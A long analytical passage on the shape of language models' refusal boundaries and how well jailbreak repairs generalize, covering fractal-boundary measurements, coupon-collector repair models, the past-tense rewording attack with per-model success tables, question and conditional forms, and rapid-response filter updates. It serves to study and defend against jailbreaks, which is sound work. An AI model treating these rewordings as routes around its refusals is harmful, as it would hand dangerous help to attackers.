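Without the ripple, each step multiplies *x* by 1 − 2*η*. Training then converges for any learning rate between 0 and 1 and diverges for any rate above 1, so the boundary is a single point. Liu added a ripple with *a* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.1, divided the learning rates from 0 to 1.5 into as many as 4 billion segments, and counted those where training diverged at only one end. The count grew almost in proportion to the number of segments, which gives a box dimension of 0.996. For boundaries on a line, the dimension can range from 0, for a few isolated points, to 1.

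The fractal appeared at about the point where the ripple made the function non-convex, so that its slope no longer always increased from left to right. This happens when *a*/*λ*² exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. The error of a neural network is almost never a convex function of its weights, so fractal boundaries could be common.

Non-convexity doesn't always make the boundary fractal, though. The basic problem that Liang and Montúfar studied is non-convex, but the region of starting weights from which training succeeds has an essentially smooth boundary. The boundary became fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249, only when they added a penalty for large weights. Even without the penalty, a tiny change in the starting weights near the boundary could lead training to a very different solution. So it can be hard to predict which solution training will reach even when it is easy to predict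 whether training will succeed.

Liu also cautions against taking the exact dimensions too literally. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 have a box dimension of 1, although they are only scattered points.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) extended the experiment to a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chat models. The model was trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, with one learning rate for the attention layers and another for the rest. Torkamandi counted a run as converged if its loss was steady and below 40% of its starting value, a stricter test than Sohl-Dickstein's, which required only that the final losses average less than the starting loss. In one region, the boundary's fractal dimension stayed between 1.96 and 1.98 as the spacing between points shrank from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹. In two other regions, the dimension was about 1.8 and between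 1.5 and 1.6, respectively.

Dimensions so close to 2 are hard to interpret, because an image of randomly coloured points would also have a dimension of 2. If training is chaotic and many runs finish near the 40% cutoff, the result could be random speckle with no repeating structure. The experiment is therefore better evidence of extreme sensitivity in training than of an organized fractal boundary. The model also had only 95,973 parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as the smallest chat models in the refusal experiments.

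### From training settings to requests

A forum comment cited Newton's method and Sohl-Dickstein's result as reasons to doubt that boundaries between categories are generally clean. The same doubt would apply to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and so to refusal. But that boundary differs in important ways from the one between successful and failed training.

A finished model is a single point in Sohl-Dickstein's images, so zooming in on that point would not show how the model responds to slightly different requests.

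A language model also processes a prompt in a fixed number of steps, such as the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a transformer's pass over a prompt is a composition of real-analytic functions, which are very smooth functions that a power series describes exactly near each point. According to *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026), the boundary of a network that uses smooth functions to sort inputs into two classes is, with probability 1, an ordinary smooth surface, which looks flat under enough magnification.

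This argument also applies to Sohl-Dickstein's experiment, so it is weaker than it seems. His runs had at most 1,000 steps, and with tanh every step is smooth, so his boundary must also become smooth at some scale too fine for him to reach. In practice, the visible detail depends on how much folding happens before the process stops. If a rule stretches a line segment to twice its length and folds it in half, then after *k* repetitions a single threshold on the folded segment corresponds to 2^*k* points on the original. That is 32 points after five repetitions and more than 4 billion after 32. A network with 32 layers could in principle have a boundary with extremely fine detail, so we need evidence of whether trained networks fold their inputs this way.

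Image classifiers don't seem to have fractal decision boundaries. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundaries directly in pixel space. For each of 100 images, they looked for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, then sampled random directions between them. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they included more directions, and the boundary's curvature was consistent. Training on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter. However, they located only one crossing in each direction, so they could have missed thin slivers of another class.

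Language models drew much more irregular boundaries in a classification task. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models labelled two-dimensional points in a prompt and asked them to classify every point on a 50-by-50 grid. Even when a straight line could separate the two classes, GPT-4o and models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters produced fragmented regions. The researchers read the open models' answers from next-token probabilities, so those models' irregular boundaries arose in a single forward pass.

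Each of these maps has only one resolution, so they don't show that the boundary is fractal. The prompt also writes coordinates as text, so neighbouring points may consist of quite different tokens. Further training of the attention layers or of the vectors that represent tokens made the boundaries smoother, which suggests that the transformer design doesn't make rough boundaries unavoidable.

The analogy has a hard limit because prompts are made of discrete tokens. Two 20-token prompts can differ by one to 20 tokens, a 20-fold range of scale, whereas Sohl-Dickstein's images span more than ten orders of magnitude. Differing answers to paraphrases show unevenness only at this coarse scale. A fractal boundary can therefore exist only in the continuous spaces inside the model, and an attacker could use its smallest pockets only if a real prompt landed in one.

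### Where repetition does enter

Each pass through the network has a fixed number of steps, but writing an answer takes many passes, and small differences can grow from one pass to the next. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) shifted the vectors that represent a prompt by a small, fixed distance and let the model generate text without random sampling. The internal states of runs that started close together moved apart in sudden jumps.

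*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies a simpler loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Instead of a single chosen token, the model's next input is the average of all possible next tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the activations. Jones notes that ordinary text generation is a different system, because its context keeps growing.

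Chaos in the text doesn't imply a fractal refusal boundary, because two answers can differ in every word and both be refusals. In many chat models, the first few words of an answer also show whether the model will refuse, which leaves small differences little time to grow. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and for some prompts, whether they refuse depends on which line of reasoning they happen to follow. If any models have refusal boundaries with fractal detail, reasoning models are the most likely to.

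The boundary's shape also depends on how we define it. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change can switch which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen and alter everything that follows. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a refusal under greedy decoding can hide harmful continuations that are nearly as likely. The compliance probability *p* includes these continuations because it sums the probabilities of all complying answers. For answers of limited length, each of those probabilities varies smoothly with the vectors that represent the prompt, so *p* does too. The surface where *p* = ½ should therefore be smoother than the boundary under greedy decoding, though *p* may still change very steeply across it.

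Refusal is itself a product of training, which also supports the analogy. If training is as sensitive as these experiments suggest, two nearly identical runs could produce models with different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs on the same data produced partly different weaknesses, although their runs were not nearly identical. But this sensitivity affects which boundary a model ends up with, and an unpredictable training process could still give each model a smooth boundary.

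### How to measure it for refusal

No one appears to have published a measurement of how a refusal boundary's detail changes with scale. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020), an early attempt to use the box dimension of image classifiers' boundaries, gave unstable results. Physicists estimate the uncertainty exponent from pairs of nearby starting points, which avoids counting boxes. For example, *Adiabatic confinement and escape in an open billiard* (2026) uses 10,000 pairs at each of several distances.

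A similar experiment on refusal could work as follows:

1. Choose two wordings of a request that have the same number of tokens, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. Take a plane through both in the space of input vectors.
2. Pick 10,000 random points on the plane and move each one a distance *e* in a random direction within it.
3. Generate an answer before and after each move with greedy decoding, and record the share of pairs, *f*(*e*), in which the model refuses once and complies once.
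4. Repeat with smaller and smaller values of *e*, over at least five decades, and plot log *f*(*e*) against log *e*.

A slope of 1 would indicate a smooth boundary, and a steady slope below 1 would indicate a fractal over the range tested. If the slope started low and rose to 1 at small distances, the boundary would have folds down to a certain scale and be smooth below it, as we would expect from a fixed number of layers. Comparing the first token alone, a full answer, and an answer after long reasoning would show whether running the model repeatedly adds detail to the boundary.

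Noise could easily make a smooth boundary look fractal. Larsen's judge gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5. Suppose the true share of pairs with different outcomes falls from 5% to 0.5% when *e* shrinks tenfold, as it would for a smooth boundary. With this judge, the measured share would fall only from about 8.4% to 4.1%, giving an estimated box dimension of about 1.7.

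Rounding errors can have the same effect. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped requests into batches, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops in the smallest model, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The experiment therefore needs a control in which *e* is zero, so any disagreement must be noise.

The slope also doesn't measure the boundary's total length. Daza and colleagues compare one disc with *N* smaller discs that have the same total area. All the edges are smooth, so the slope is 1 in both cases, but the small discs have √*N* times the total edge length. Similarly, if compliance were split among 10,000 small round pockets of equal size instead of one large one, the boundary would be 100 times longer without being fractal. For someone trying to repair a model, the number of separate pockets could matter more than whether their edges are fractal.

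## How the shape of a boundary limits what one repair can cover

Fixing one known jailbreak might stop thousands of others or none, depending on the shape of the model's refusal boundary. Three idealized shapes are a single flat boundary in slightly the wrong place, a moderate number of separate weak regions, and a very large number of isolated failures. One repair would be expected to prevent a different number of other failures in each case, though real boundaries could mix all three.

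### Three shapes and what a repair does to each

Suppose first that the boundary is flat but its threshold is a little too high. Lowering the threshold just enough to fix one failure also fixes every failure that fell short by less. If testing finds failures at random, each new one is equally likely to rank anywhere among the remaining failures by how far it fell short, so fixing it removes half of them on average.

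The repairs also increase over-refusal. The table shows the results of the signal-detection formulas with a separation of *d′* = 2.4, starting from the looser threshold that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured and assuming that each repair removes half of the failures.

| Repairs made | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 4% |
| 1 | 13% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 19% |
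| 3 | 3.3% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 40% |

Four repairs stop nearly everything, but the model then refuses two in five harmless requests.

Now suppose the boundary is sound except in 20 regions, such as requests in Base64 or requests inside a short story. Refusing everything in one region fixes every failure there and none elsewhere. How much this bothers users depends on which harmless requests share the region. Refusing all Base64 would bother few people compared with refusing all fiction.

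In the third case, each failure is a particular combination of request and wording, and the model refuses nearly everything around it, so fixing one failure fixes only that one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives an extreme example, a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost never rational, so the classifier would pass any random test. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and correcting any finite number of them would make no noticeable difference.

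*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that failures in image classifiers instead fill broad, connected regions, and that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. This argument assumed that networks behave almost linearly near an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks use.

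A precise repair to an isolated failure makes the model refuse almost no additional harmless requests, but the effects of many repairs can add up. If each one makes the model refuse another 0.01% of harmless requests, 1,000 repairs could raise the refusal rate on those requests by 10 percentage points. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of accumulation in *PatchBench*, because they found that repairs that block close variants of a harmful prompt often block similar harmless prompts too.

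### Patch regions

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, offer a way to calculate how long repairs take. Their model groups attacks into patch regions, each a family of attacks that the same repair can fix, typically because they exploit the same mechanism. Testing and repair proceed in rounds, under four assumptions:

- The set of attacks is finite and does not change.
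- In every round, testing has at least some minimum chance of finding a working attack in each region that still contains one.
- Finding one attack leads to a repair that covers its whole region by the next round.
- Later updates preserve earlier repairs.

Under these assumptions, Majumdar and Chavan prove that, with probability 1, the defence eventually covers every attack. If the chance of finding region *i* is at least *η*ᵢ in each round, the expected number of rounds is at most the sum of 1/*η*ᵢ over all regions.

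When failures are isolated, each region contains a single attack. A flat boundary fits this model of regions less neatly, because how much a repair covers depends on how far the discovered attack fell short of the threshold. If the developer moves the threshold far enough, one region effectively contains every attack.

The theorem does not account for over-refusal, so a filter that blocked every prompt would count as complete protection. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers keep a growing list of attacks the filter must block and another of harmless prompts it must let through, and check every update against both.

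### The coupon-collector calculation

Suppose there are *N* equally likely attacks, each round of testing draws one at random, and a repair covers only the attack drawn. When *k* attacks are still open, a draw finds one of them with probability *k*/*N*, so the next new find takes *N*/*k* rounds on average. Adding up these waits from *k* = *N* down to *k* = 1 gives

expected rounds = *N*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) = *N* · *H*ₙ

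Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who buys cereal boxes until they have every coupon. If a repair instead covers a whole region, and the attacks fall into *m* regions of equal size, the same argument gives *m* · *H*ₘ.

For 1,000 isolated attacks, *H*ₙ is about 7.49, so clearing them takes about 7,500 rounds. Only 1,000 of those rounds turn up a new attack, and the rest turn up attacks the developer has already repaired. If the same 1,000 attacks fall into 20 regions of 50, clearing them takes about 72 rounds. After 72 rounds in the isolated case, the developer would have repaired only about 70 of the 1,000.

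The last ten isolated attacks take about 2,900 rounds, nearly two-fifths of the total, and the last one alone takes 1,000.

### Regions that testing rarely finds

These figures are the defender's best case. Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues (2015), in *Optimization results for a generalized coupon collector problem*, proved that collecting takes the least time when all the coupons are equally likely. Suppose 19 of the 20 regions are equally easy to find, but testing finds the last in only one round in 1,000. The expected total then rises from 72 rounds to slightly over 1,000, because finding that one region takes 1,000 rounds on average. The total therefore depends more on how hard the rarest region is to find than on the number of regions.

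Large software systems have the same problem. If a test has probability *E*ᵢ of triggering bug *i*, the bug survives *t* tests with probability *e*^(−*E*ᵢ*t*), which shrinks quickly. But in a system with many bugs that differ widely in *E*ᵢ, the chance that the next test fails shrinks only as

*k*/*t*

where *k* is a constant. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, derived this rule and compared it with bug records from commercial software. Testing removes the easy bugs early, and the ones left are always those that are hard to find at the current level of effort.

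With 20 equally likely regions, 2.5% of random attacks would still work after 72 rounds, and doubling the testing would cut this to 0.06%. Under the *k*/*t* rule, doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. Brady and colleagues observe that when a new tester takes over software that seems reliable, they often find important bugs quickly because they test different things. A red team (people hired to attack a system) that has stopped finding jailbreaks has therefore learned little about what another team would find.

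### An attacker who chooses

An attacker needs only one failure that the developer has missed, and doesn't have to look for it at random. As Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard*, this favours the attacker even when the defender does far more testing. Suppose a product has a million equally obscure bugs, of which the defender has found 100,000 and the attacker has found one. The chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug is only 10%. If there were 20 regions instead of a million bugs, a defender with the same resources would almost certainly have closed them all.

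An attacker can also start from the repair. In *P2Patch* (2026), a study of ordinary software, an automated attacker got around 41 of 101 patches that had blocked the attacks they were made for. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an attacker that kept adapting won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code.

The shape of the boundary also affects how far an attacker has to look. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random noise with standard deviation *σ* to images. If a classifier with a flat boundary gets a share *μ* of the noisy copies wrong, its nearest failure is at distance

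*d* = −*σ* · *z*(*μ*)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations, as before. With *σ* = 0.1 and *μ* = 1%, the distance is 0.23. For an image made of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. Random changes of that size cause an error only once in 100 tries, but an attacker who picks the right direction needs a change 24 times smaller.

A flat boundary is the best case here too. Ford and colleagues use a known theorem to show that, for a given error rate, no other shape keeps typical noisy images farther from a failure. Spreading the same error rate across many small pockets puts nearly every input closer to a failure. The theorem applies to continuous inputs with bell-curve noise, so it extends only loosely to prompts.

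Repairs based on random testing also do little against such an attacker. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a digit classifier trained on randomly altered images still misclassified 86 to 90% of attacked images, about as many as with no special training. Training on attacked images reduced this to 17.9%.

Repairing a flat boundary forces an attacker to push further in the same direction, which may eventually make the request useless to them. If the boundary has weak regions instead, the attacker can move to one that the repair didn't cover.

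Attackers have costs as well, and may give up before they run out of failures to find. In a second model, Majumdar and Chavan let the defender commit to a rate *m* of finding vulnerabilities and a rate *μ* of repairing them once an attacker has got in. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend searching. The best choice is none at all if

*m* · *μ* ≥ *v* · *r* / *c*

where *v* is what a working attack earns per unit of time, *r* is how productive searching is, and *c* is its cost. In their illustrative example, the right-hand side is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1, which gives the attacker a 50% chance of success. Doubling both rates would deter the attacker completely. A boundary with many scattered failures would presumably make searching more productive, and so make deterrence more expensive.

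### Repairs that fail, come undone or open new failures

The calculation is fairly robust to repairs that sometimes fail. If a repair closes its region only half the time, the expected number of rounds for 20 regions doubles from 72 to 144.

Losing earlier repairs is more serious. Cruciani and Dudeja (2026), in *The Careless Coupon Collector's Problem*, study a collector who, after every round, loses each coupon with probability *p*. With *n* kinds of coupon, the share in the collection settles near

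(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *np*)

Suppose each repair has a 0.1% chance of coming undone in each round, perhaps because the developer keeps retraining the model. With 20 regions, coverage settles at about 98%, and reaching full coverage takes only a little longer than before. With 1,000 isolated failures, coverage settles at about 50%, because at that point old repairs come undone as fast as the developer makes new ones. In practice, all 1,000 will never be repaired at the same time, because the expected wait is on the order of 2^1000 rounds.

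A repair might also cause new failures elsewhere. If each repair causes *b* new failures on average, clearing *N* failures takes an expected total of *N*/(1 − *b*) repairs. The number of repairs doubles at *b* = 0.5 and grows tenfold at *b* = 0.9. Once *b* reaches 1, the expected total is infinite.

### A set of attacks that grows

New features bring new attacks. For example, models that accept longer prompts are vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Majumdar and Chavan show that a developer can eventually repair every attack on an endless list and still never be fully protected. If the developer repairs the attacks in order, one per round, some attack later in the list still works after every round.

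The number of failures open at once depends on how quickly testing finds them. If a new failure appears every 100 rounds and takes 1,000 rounds to find, about ten will be open at any time. If it takes 20 rounds to find, an average of 0.2 will be open. Repairs that cover whole regions also help because a new attack that falls inside a closed region never works.

### Predictions for the repair experiments

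A repair should pass a test on new requests that use the same attack whether the boundary is flat or has weak regions, so this test can't distinguish the two. Only tests with attacks from other families can. Measuring the change in over-refusal as well helps show whether the repair merely lowered the threshold for refusal.

The table gives predictions for a repair made from a few examples of one attack. The predictions assume that each weak region corresponds to one attack family, although a region could span several families or cover only part of one.

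| Shape | Same attack, new request | New attack, same family | Different family | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary, threshold moved | Stopped, unless it falls further short than the known failures | Same rule | Same rule | More refusals of anything borderline |
| Separate weak regions | Stopped | Mostly stopped | Still works | More refusals of prompts that resemble the attack |
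| Isolated failures | Mostly still works | Still works | Still works | Little change per repair, but costs add up |

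## Requests in the past tense, and the repair that followed

Chat models that refuse to explain how to do something harmful will sometimes explain how people did it in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found this gap in ten models and then closed it in one. Developers had trained most of these models to refuse harmful requests, apparently without much thought about tense, so the results show how far refusal training generalizes without deliberate effort.

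### Twenty rewordings of each request

The study used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each one as a question about the past, such as how people made Molotov cocktails instead of how to make one. Each request got 20 attempts, each with a new rewording and a new answer. An attack succeeded if a judge found at least one of the 20 answers harmful.

The table compares direct requests with questions about the past and the future. GPT-4 was the judge for all figures except those in the Llama-3 70B column.

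| Model | Direct | Past | Past (Llama-3 70B as judge) | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
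| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

All the judges found the effect, but their estimates of its size differ. A third judge, which applied a fixed rule, gave attack success rates between 32% and 82% for past-tense requests. Llama-3 8B was the most resistant, though it was the only model with a system prompt chosen to encourage refusal.

Resistance to adversarial suffixes did not extend to past-tense requests. R2D2 had been trained to resist such suffixes, yet nearly every past-tense attack on it worked. The contrast is clearer in GPT-4o because it refused almost all direct requests. According to the Llama judge, suffixes made on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o, while past-tense questions succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

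OpenAI had trained the two o1 models to reason about its safety policies before answering. Some summaries of that reasoning described the request as possibly harmful, but the model then answered because the question was historical. Many of these answers would have been less useful to an attacker. For example, some gave general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. A separate filter that screened requests to these models blocked 78% of the direct ones but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

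### One attempt compared with twenty

The rise from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o overstates the effect of tense, because the past-tense requests had 20 attempts each and the direct requests seem to have had only one. With a single attempt, past-tense requests succeeded 57% of the time. Repetition alone can't explain the 88%, however. If direct requests succeed 1% of the time on average, then with 20 attempts each, no more than about 18% of them would succeed even once.

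Repeating a request helps only if it sometimes works. If every past-tense question had a 57% chance on each try, three tries would succeed on 92% of the requests and 20 tries on practically all. But success rates often began to level off after about ten attempts, and GPT-4o's reached only 88%, so some requests must have had a high chance of success on every attempt while others had almost none. Judge errors also add up over 20 attempts, so some recorded successes may be false.

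The attack worked almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm in most models, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more obvious warning words, which remain when the tense changes. The attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. A user can request general knowledge by asking about the past, but can't easily request a new poem that way. The rewording can therefore change the request as well as its tense, which may explain some of the difference in refusals.

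### Tense or question form

Questions about the future succeeded less often than questions about the past in every model. The difference was largest in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at nearly 50 percentage points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat historical questions as more innocent. Either way, models with refusal training seem to treat a question about the future more like a direct request. The size of the difference is less certain because the paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions in place of the future-tense ones, so the exact wording of the latter is unclear.

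Future-tense questions still worked far better than direct requests in most models, so the past tense can't be the whole cause. Both rewordings also turn commands into questions. *Mood Matters* separated the two changes by putting each JailbreakBench request into eight grammatical forms. Under greedy decoding, Gemma 2 2B complied with this many of the 100 harmful requests:

| Form | Requests answered |
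|---|---|
| Command | 0 |
| Question, present tense | 11 |
| Question, future tense | 12 |
| Question, past tense | 17 |
| Conditional (hypothetical) | 24 |

Question form accounts for most of the effect here. The past tense adds only six requests, too few to be sure that it matters. Question form also reduced refusals in a larger model, without a change of tense. In *Question, Then Affirm*, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 29.6% of prompts containing a harmful statement but only 8.3% when the statement was rephrased as a question.

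### Why refusal might cross languages but not tenses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They suggest this happens because a model internally represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. Different tenses mean different things, so the model has to represent them differently, and refusal learned in one tense may not carry over to another.

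Later evidence broadly supports the first half of this explanation. Refusal directions from many languages are nearly parallel, although refusal remained weak in Yoruba. The evidence on tense is more mixed. *Mood Matters* trained a simple classifier on model activations to separate harmful commands from similar-looking harmless ones. It was about 70% accurate on new commands and about as accurate on the other forms, including past-tense questions. The models therefore seem to represent harm in much the same way across tenses, though a classifier this weak could miss some differences.

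Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, reached a different result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse direct harmful requests, then tested it on four kinds of attack it had not been trained on, including past-tense requests. In plots of the model's activations, these attacks were separate from direct harmful requests and overlapped with harmless ones. This fits the idea of separate representations, but such plots can also reflect whether the model is about to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found for activations at the end of the prompt.

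Both results make sense if refusal depends on grammatical form as well as on harm. *Mood Matters* tested this by amplifying an internal feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands. The model then refused every harmful request it had answered when the request wasn't phrased as a command, whereas amplifying random features produced refusals only 18% of the time. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half or more of the harmless lookalike requests it had answered before. Suppressing the feature made the model give harmful answers to only 8% of the commands it had refused, so other signals can sustain refusal without it. Tense can therefore weaken the link from harm to refusal, and may not hide the harm from the model as the original explanation proposed.

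### Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They paired 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests with a short refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. To limit over-refusal, they also mixed in ordinary conversations, from about 900 in one version to about 19,300 in another, and kept the number of refusals the same.

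They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. For the attack success rates, they again allowed 20 attempts per request and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
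| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair generalizes to new requests, since training on 50 requests also reduced failures on the other 50. It would have done little for those if each failure had been an isolated combination of request and wording.

The version with 2% refusals also became better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests. Under the signal-detection formulas, lowering the refusal threshold enough to cut attack success from 74% to 24% would have raised over-refusal from 3% to about 30%, but it rose only to 6%. That version also did better than Llama-3 8B, which let through 27% of the attacks and refused 19% of the harmless requests. The version with 5% refusals eliminated the remaining successful attacks but refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests.

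These figures may still understate how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests. The harmless requests tested were direct ones, so they don't show how the model treats innocent questions about history. A model that had learned to refuse most past-tense questions on sensitive topics would do well on this test. The ordinary conversations probably taught the repaired model to answer some questions about the past, but a proper check would need harmless past-tense questions on the same topics as the harmful ones.

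### Other rewordings

After the repair, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested only direct and past-tense requests. Rewording requests as future-tense questions had worked for 25% of them on the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, and repeating that test would have shown whether the repair also worked against a closely related rewording. As it stands, the results don't show whether the repair covers only the past tense or many kinds of question.

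*Mood Matters* gives a better idea of how refusal spreads between forms of request. It compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained from the base model for the study: one with no refusal examples, one with refusals of commands only, and one with refusals of requests in mixed forms. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Form of harmful request | No refusal examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
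|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Training the model to refuse commands partly protected it against questions in every tense but gave almost no protection against conditionals. Past-tense questions already succeeded more often than other questions before the model had seen any refusal examples, so refusal training did not create the whole gap. Training on mixed forms nearly closed the gap, but commands then succeeded 23% of the time, probably because fewer of the refusal examples were commands. The mixed training data also included every form in the test, so this experiment doesn't show protection against an unseen form either.

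A repair can even make related attacks more effective. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studied unfinished prompts, which lead the model to continue them. Training a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt left it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds.

Repairs that teach the model to reason about safety may extend further. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) trained two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a small number of direct harmful requests paired with reasoning about why to refuse. Past-tense attack success fell from 88.6% to 16.8% in one model and from 89.4% to 17.2% in the other, although the training included no past-tense attacks. Before this training, both models also answered about 80% of direct harmful requests, so the repair restored refusal in general. Afterwards, past-tense attacks still succeeded two to three times as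 often as direct requests.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Open-weight models are still sensitive to grammatical form. *Mood Matters* tested 16 of them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and allowed ten attempts per request. Conditional requests had the highest attack success in every model, 15 to 71 percentage points above commands, so past-tense questions no longer look like the most effective attack. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight model families the larger one had the wider gap between conditionals and commands.

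Image generators have a similar weakness. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, found that rewording requests in the past tense got three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, to produce harmful images, and that the future tense again worked less well. The paper gives inconsistent success rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The evidence is less direct for the strongest closed chat models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the tense of a request costs almost nothing, so it is unlikely to be a reliable attack on those two models in these areas. They might still respond differently to past-tense questions about less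 dangerous subjects, which developers guard less heavily.

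## Updating a filter from a handful of known jailbreaks

After discovering a jailbreak, a developer can update the filter that screens prompts instead of retraining the chat model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen very few examples of each attack. It used six attack strategies and also tested new variants of each, whereas the past-tense repair concerned one kind of rewording.

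### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues put the same filter, Llama Guard 2, in front of three chat models, GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. A simulated developer then saw a few successful examples of each jailbreak strategy, or in some tests only one. Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts per strategy to generate similar attacks, each time summarizing how an example worked and writing a new prompt that applied the same method to a different harmful request. They call this jailbreak proliferation.

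They compared five ways of using the examples and the generated variants:

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Trains Llama Guard 2 further on jailbreaks and harmless prompts |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match jailbreaks but not harmless prompts |
| Embedding classifier | Fits a simple classifier to vectors that represent each prompt's meaning |
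| Examples in context | Shows the filter the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt |
| Defensive suffix | A language model writes a reminder of the chat model's principles, to append to the user's prompt |

The generated variants did not always preserve the intended request. In one, a request for a bomb made from household items became a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. Training on such a variant teaches the filter to block a nearly harmless request.

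### Success rates after one example

Peng and colleagues measured generalization to two kinds of attacks. In-distribution attacks apply the same strategy to new harmful requests. Out-of-distribution attacks use a variant of the strategy that the developer has not seen, as if an attacker had modified it to get past the update.

The fine-tuned filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% in distribution and 93.6% out of distribution. An attack that had worked 40% of the time would work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 2.6% in the new variant. The text patterns also cut in-distribution success more than 15-fold after one example, but both the text patterns and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on new variants than the fine-tuned filter did. More examples generally improved the defences.

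With one example per strategy and no variants, attacks on the fine-tuned filter succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the maximum number of variants. When there were fewer variants, the researchers repeated the data to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples rather than a larger training set. The generating model's strength mattered less than the number of variants. Going from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) reduced attack success against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, though not steadily, and barely helped the other defences.

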